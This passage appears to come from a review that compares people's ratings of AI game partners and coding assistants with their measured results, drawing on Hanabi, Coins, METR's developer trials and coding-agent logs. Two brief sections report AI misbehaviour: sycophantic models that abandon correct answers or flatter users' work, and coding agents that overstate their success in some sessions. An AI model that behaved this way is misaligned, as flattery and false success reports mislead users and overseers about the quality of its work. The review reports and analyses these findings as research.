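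The researchers measured the variety of an agent's moves by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of moves of a given kind. With 20 kinds of move, entropy is 0 for an agent that always makes the same one and about 3.0 for one that uses all 20 equally. The random agent had the highest entropy, 2.91, and the lowest rating, so people evidently don't value variety for its own sake. Among the other agents, variety may be a sign of more sophisticated play.

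The evidence about visibly irrational moves is stronger, because players could click a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. When players clicked after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. Such plays made up at most about 1% of moves in games between agents. When players clicked after a discard, 13% of the time the agent should have known that the discarded card was playable, which was also a very rare mistake.

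The researchers estimate that an agent's rating drops by 9 points when it discards playable cards one percentage point more often. No agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate goes beyond the data. The agents also differed in many other ways, so the drop in rating may have other causes.

Some of the best-rated agents were also among the best performers. Three agents trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions, had some of the highest ratings, and one of them had the highest score of all when playing with a copy of itself. People scored higher with these three than with Other-Play and a similar agent, although those two did best in the developers' test with unrelated AI partners. For these five agents, people's ratings agreed with the scores people achieved, while the developers' test ranked the two groups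 in the wrong order.

The larger study did not clearly repeat the 2021 result, since SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. Many of the new participants had never played Hanabi, while most of the 2021 participants considered themselves experts. Novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents about the same, so the mix of players could explain why the results differed.

### Warmth and competence

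In Hanabi, both players get the same score, so an agent can't gain at its partner's expense. It can in Coins, the game McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Two players move around a room and collect coins in either player's colour. In the basic version, a player earns one point for every coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The pair's combined score is highest when each player collects only their own colour.

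The researchers trained a selfish agent to maximise its own points and a generous one to value both players' points equally. They also made a clumsy version of each, which replaced half of its moves with random ones. After each one-minute round, participants rated how warm and well-intentioned the agent seemed, which gave a warmth score, and how competent and intelligent it seemed, which gave a competence score. People rated the generous agents as much warmer and the clumsy ones as less competent.

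The first two studies, with 101 and 99 people, measured stated preference, meaning which agent people said they preferred. Each participant played 12 rounds and compared every pair of agents. The second study added two points to every outcome so nobody could lose points.

The third study measured revealed preference, meaning what people choose when the choice has consequences. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next paid round with the same agent or alone.

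McKee and colleagues tested how well three kinds of information predicted these preferences. The table gives each model's *R*², roughly the share of variation it explained, and, in brackets, its AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complicated models. A higher *R*² and a lower AIC are better. Figures can be compared only within a column.

| Information in the model | Study 1, stated | Study 2, stated | Study 3, revealed |
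|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person played with | 0.36 (1,662) | 0.40 (1,609) | 0.19 (373) |
| The person's own score | 0.36 (1,697) | 0.21 (2,049) | 0.10 (391) |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 (1,611) | 0.50 (1,510) | 0.24 (356) |

Perceived warmth and competence best predicted people's preferences in all three studies. Score also explained much of the variation, especially in the first study, where it did as well as knowing which agents the person had played with. When McKee and colleagues put all the predictors into one model, both warmth and score still predicted preference. In the first study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 3.0, and the same increase in the difference in score multiplied them by 2.1.

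Score may have predicted people's preferences less well in the second study because the rules had changed. If a selfish partner takes five coins of the participant's colour, the participant loses 10 points under the first rules. Under the second, she only misses the chance to collect those coins herself. If she would not have reached them anyway, her score is unaffected, but she may still resent the partner for taking them.

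In both studies of stated preference, people liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, once the researchers had controlled for warmth. They preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, which makes sense given the payoffs. In the first study, a skilled selfish partner that took five of the participant's coins would cost her a dollar, while a clumsy one that took three would cost her 60 cents. An agent's competence helps a user only if the agent uses it on the user's behalf. In the third study, perceived competence had no clear effect on whether people kept playing.

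The design of these studies gives warmth an advantage over score as a predictor of preference. Participants saw the last few coins that anyone had collected but no running total, so they could not compare their exact scores. They may have rated a partner as less warm partly because they thought it was losing them points. The same person also gave both the warmth rating and the preference, often within minutes, and someone may call an agent cold because they dislike it. People scored more points with the generous agents too, so the experiment does not show how much warmth would matter if partners earned them equal points.

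In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), as in the robot experiments by Gurney and colleagues, people who did better gave their partner higher ratings. Players who won rated their trust in an AI teammate at 3.36 out of 6, compared with 2.44 for those who did not. The study does not show whether winning raised trust or whether the players who won had worked better with the agent.

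### Language-model partners

Language models have a new problem in fast games, because a model that thinks for longer may act too late. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, first had several models play Overcooked alone. Small models answered quickly but often chose useless actions, while reasoning models were too slow. All of them did worse than a simple program with fixed rules.

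The researchers then combined the two approaches, using a rule-based program for each immediate action and a language model in the background to infer what the human was trying to do and adjust the rules. With human partners, this agent outperformed other language-model agents and received better ratings. The models are now old, and newer ones may need less help, but speed is likely to affect both the score and how a partner feels to work with.

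Ratings and results matched less closely in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), where 15 people fought AI opponents. Agents that combined a language-model planner with learned combat skills won 25.6% of their games against human teams. Scripted agents won 13.3%, and agents with learned skills but no planner won 1.1%.

Participants rated the agents with the planner highest for skill, coordination, enjoyment and human-likeness. But they found the agents without a planner just as challenging, even though those agents almost never won. Five people chose the agents without a planner as the most human-like, compared with one who chose the scripted agents. The sample is small, and people may want different things from an opponent than from a partner.

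### Is it a mistake to prefer a lower-scoring partner?

Preferring a lower-scoring partner is a mistake if the person wants points and misjudges which partner brings more of them. Participants may have made a similar mistake in the first Hanabi experiment, where they called SmartBot the better player although the scores did not clearly differ. The player who totalled 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot gave up about 12 points a game by preferring SmartBot. At the later study's rate of a dollar a point, about $12 a game would be a high price for a partner that was easier to understand.

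Even so, three games are a small sample, and each score depends partly on the shuffle. Players may also have expected to do better with SmartBot once they knew it well. An understandable partner lets a person plan ahead and notice when something has gone wrong, and these benefits may take more than three games to affect the score.

The score can also leave out what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. A partner trained to maximise the score may spoil the plan of a player who wants to make tomato soup anyway. If the player is cooking for fun, that partner is worse despite its higher score. This argument is weaker for a diagnostic aid, because the patient needs the right answer whether or not the doctor enjoys the collaboration.

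It is harder to judge whether people are right to dislike strange moves. They can be right to lose trust in an agent that discards a card when the available information shows the card is useful, because the discard is unlikely to be part of a better plan. But when the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, observers at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, and the move later proved decisive. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining such moves to people beforehand. Explanation seems better when the move is good, because avoiding the move would make the agent more popular but lower its score.

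Researchers can measure how a partner feels to work with separately from the result. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner seems and another about the sense of being a team. In three studies with 409 people, both distinguished more cooperative partners from less cooperative ones. Questionnaires like these could show what people value in a partner when the game scores are equal.

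An experiment could settle whether people are misjudging the score or knowingly giving up points for something else. Players would see their average score with each partner, then choose one for further games that paid by the point. Those who had misjudged the score should switch to the higher-scoring partner, while those who cared more about predictability or fair play should keep the partner they preferred and accept less money. The Coins players made a choice that affected their pay but never saw their totals, and the Hanabi players knew their scores but could not choose their partner.

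## User opinions of AI assistants and measured work results

People can badly misjudge how much an AI assistant helps them, even after many hours of use. The evidence that they prefer worse assistants to better ones is weaker, because the studies that report such a preference found small or uncertain differences in results. People at work rarely learn how long a task would have taken without the assistant, or how well another assistant would have done it, whereas players of a game can see their score.

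### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people help from one AI in three forms. Participants played a trading game in groups of three, with coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. The group's score was the total value it gained by trading, as a share of the most it could have gained.

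Every group played three games in random order, one with each form of help. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already planned. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn. All three forms used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

After the games, participants said which form they would prefer if they played again. The comparison groups without AI came from an earlier experiment with 72 people.

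| Form of help | People who preferred it | Group score | *p*-value against no AI | *p*-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 107 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 37 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 47 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| No AI | 52 | 0.54 | | |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser although they did best with the delegate. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive at best. Making three comparisons increases the probability of getting a low *p*-value by chance, so the researchers' correction multiplies the lowest one by three, which raises it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Individual players gained slightly more with the delegate than people without AI did, but the difference was not significant even before correction (*p* = 0.07).

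These tests may understate the gap between the delegate and the adviser. The same 81 groups played with both, so comparing the two directly would remove the effect of differences between groups, unlike the comparison with an earlier experiment.

Even if the delegate helped groups, a player who preferred the adviser may have judged her own interests correctly. About half of the gain went to players who never used the delegate to make an offer. They scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for those who used it and 0.179 for people without AI. The delegates tended to propose larger, less even trades that gave the other side more, so a player could benefit when her partners delegated and she did not. However, players chose whether to delegate, so those who delegated may also have differed in skill from those who did not.

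Players' use of the forms also differed less than their stated preferences. More than twice as many players preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate, but they used the adviser for 55% of their offers and the delegate for 49%. They sent 71% of the adviser's offers unchanged.

The experiment compared ways of using one model, so it can't show that people would choose a worse model over a better one. Some participants valued control for its own sake, and one liked the adviser because "I still have full control". Others may not have known that the AI was good at the game. The instructions did not include this, and one game with each way of using it was not enough to find out.

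### Benchmark scores, ratings and programming speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared better and worse models. In the experiment, 243 programmers, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. Some had no AI, and the others each had one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. All seven models are now obsolete.

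People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines the typing and chat versions of each model, except GPT-4o, which people used only in chat.

| Model | Seconds saved per task | Helpfulness rating, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 6.9 |
| CodeLlama-7b | −10 | 4.2 |

Programmers generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. In chat, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on a standard coding benchmark, and people finished tasks 23% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8% faster with it (95% interval from 11% slower to 25% faster). No model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed.

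Mozannar and colleagues report that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. The rank correlation between the two columns in the table is 0. But that result depends heavily on CodeLlama-34b, which saved time but got the lowest rating. Without it, the correlation is 0.5, and the two rankings match except for the order of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, whose effects on speed did not clearly differ.

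Programmers complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions often didn't take into account the code they had already written or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers also took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. Programmers accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b, although chance could explain that gap. The experiment shows that an irritating model can get a low rating and still save time, but it included too few models to show that programmers' ratings are generally a poor guide to performance.

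People rated chat much more helpful than suggestions that appeared as they typed, although they performed about equally well with either. Each person used only one model, so nobody who rated CodeLlama-34b could compare it with a worse one.

Many companies measure the success of coding assistants by how often users accept their suggestions. How often users keep the code they accept may be a more useful measure. Programmers kept accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and they also saved more time with CodeLlama-34b.

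### Believed and measured speed

Besides comparing models, users need to judge whether an assistant helps at all. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 programmers. The researchers work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI for each.

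Tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers judged time fairly well in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw the difference AI made. Each did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks varied in length, so they would have learned little from comparing the averages. Without good evidence, they remained almost as optimistic about AI as they were at the start.

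The developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Some said it took less effort with AI. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they were not following it blindly, but a developer can lose time asking for suggestions even when correctly rejecting every bad one.

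The slowdown does not apply to current AI. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that Anthropic has long since replaced. They also knew their projects very well, so an assistant had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for unfamiliar or smaller projects, or for better models.

### Later measurements

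A second experiment by METR (2026) began in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so neither result is statistically clear.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged participation too.

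This kind of selection can hide a real gain. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 15% overall. If the developer keeps half of those 30 tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 9%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

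Turning down paid work is stronger evidence of a preference than a survey answer. But it does not prove that AI saves time, because people may also give up income for comfort. In the first trial, developers tended to keep using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

Records of output also suggest large gains. Researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that tools that complete code as the user types raised coding activity by 40%. According to MIT Sloan, the rise was 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone. But the gains in finished products were smaller, and more code does not necessarily mean more useful work.

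People's own estimates are higher still. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. Their median estimate was that they worked three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time per task. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question.

Both kinds of estimate can be accurate. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even though the project hardly needed one. Saving time on a task that nobody would otherwise have done adds little value.

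Some respondents appear to have exaggerated. METR could inspect the work of two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and it judged both claimed gains too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected. The survey had no outside measure of results, and few of the people invited by email replied, so it cannot show how large the average error was.

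### Flattery, length and confidence

Users can also rate an assistant more highly because of how it talks to them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or flatter them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes research in which sycophantic models changed correct answers under pressure and gave work more favourable feedback when users said it was their own. The paper also cites a study in which a sycophantic assistant made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

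In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one. Their trust in its capability and reliability was 6% higher when they imagined a conversation and 8% higher when they had a real one. Their trust in its integrity was 6% and 9% higher, respectively.

An 8% increase would raise a trust rating from 5 to 5.4, a modest effect that could still reverse the ranking of two similar agents. If users' ratings rose by one point for every ten percentage points of accuracy, as in the earlier example with four agents, flattery would raise ratings by about as much as four extra percentage points of accuracy.

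Neither trust score measures whether the model's answers were good, so the experiments show that agreement raises trust, but not that people preferred less accurate answers. In a factual task, sycophancy can reduce accuracy. Suppose an assistant would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but a user wrongly disputes ten of the right answers and the assistant gives in each time. Its accuracy falls to 70%, while the user sees it agree more often.

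*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* provides a better test by measuring both opinions and results for four versions of an assistant, from objective to strongly flattering. It compares users' opinions with benchmark scores, the changes people made to a piece of writing and the quality of the final text. Its review of earlier work also suggests that flattery does not always increase trust, since the effect depends on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement.

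Long answers can likewise please or annoy users. Programmers in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues complained about the time it took to read long explanations, and one wanted the chat assistant to "stick to code only". They could check the code by running it, so an explanation may have added little. People who can't check an answer may rely more on how thorough it looks. In the quiz tournament, for example, quotation marks in an AI's explanation predicted which answer teams chose, though they were only a weak sign that the answer was right.

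A confident tone is a problem if it hides failure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, collected from developers who agreed to publish their logs. It cites an analysis that found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of these sessions. If such cases were independent, someone who used an agent for 50 sessions would have about a 60% chance of encountering at least one such case.

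Users can become overconfident in their own work too. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure. The assistant was an early one, but security flaws remain hard to notice because a program can work normally for years before anyone exploits them.

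### Experts and novices

Expert users give coding agents more to do, and their sessions succeed more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, such as reading or editing a file, compared with 12 for an expert.

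Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users.

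Expertise here meant knowing the particular task. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without being able to code. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, only slightly more than the 26% for people in other jobs.

These figures may overstate the benefit of expertise, because a language model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent more often than the agent corrected the user, so a user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kinds and values, which makes it less likely that experts chose easier work but doesn't correct any errors in the expertise ratings.

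An expert can succeed more often with an agent than a novice does and still gain less from it. Suppose a novice completes 20% of tasks alone and 50% with an agent, while an expert completes 85% alone and 90% with it. The agent adds 30 percentage points for the novice and 5 for the expert. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

Cursor reports that, in a study of tens of thousands of its users, junior developers accepted more of the code suggested as they typed, while senior developers accepted more code from agents. Developers with one standard deviation more years of experience accepted agents' code at about a 6% higher rate.

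Senior developers may accept more of the agents' code because they are too trusting, but they may also get better code because they give clearer instructions. They wrote more plans before starting, which fits the second explanation. Acceptance rates alone cannot show which explanation is right, and Cursor has an interest in showing that skilled programmers like its agents.

### How far people let coding agents act unchecked

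Programmers can let an agent run commands and change files without asking first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The increase may reflect growing trust, but it could also occur if users who approve actions automatically are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve actions automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 continue but only 30 of the others do, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behavior. The original settings also required people to approve each action by hand, so some users may have needed time to find the automatic option.

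People who approve everything automatically can still supervise the agent. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had stopped checking each step and instead watched for problems. They may also have given the agent harder work, which needed more correction.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

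Researchers need to know which actions were dangerous to judge whether a 97% approval rate reflects over-reliance. If 97% of the actions were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Since August 2026, new sessions on most personal and team plans have used an automated check by default, so later records will be weaker evidence of how much supervision people would choose for themselves.

According to Cursor, 86.6% of its most engaged users started a task while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile of engagement. Users who run agents in parallel have less time to watch each one.

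There is less evidence on whether people give better models more freedom. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports Cursor figures showing that users accepted more code from more expensive models. If price roughly reflects quality, users relied somewhat more on better models. But people may choose expensive models for different tasks, and the CodeLlama-34b experiment suggests that acceptance can be a poor measure of how much a model helps.

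The time users let Claude Code work in its longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. If users had immediately given each better model more freedom, the figure should have risen in steps. The gradual rise is consistent with the slow changes in belief found in experiments, but users were also taking on larger projects and the product was improving. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these records.

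Researchers can use Baumann and colleagues' logs to compare which code programmers kept with how secure it was. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the programmer saved to the project. The share of such sessions, known as vibe coding, rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in later months.

| Who wrote the saved code | Agent's code that the programmer kept | Security flaws per 1,000 lines |
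|---|---|---|
| Almost all by the agent | 65% | 0.47 |
| Agent and programmer | 56% | 0.15 |
| Programmer only | – | 0.12 |

Programmers kept more of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions, although the code saved from those sessions had about three times as many security flaws as code they wrote together with the agent. They may have checked the agent's code less, or it may have met their requests better in other ways. They still objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the code it wrote.

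An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and some of them may be harmless in practice. Programmers also chose how to work, so the projects probably differed in type as well as in who wrote the code. Still, we would expect this pattern if people mainly correct the errors they can see.
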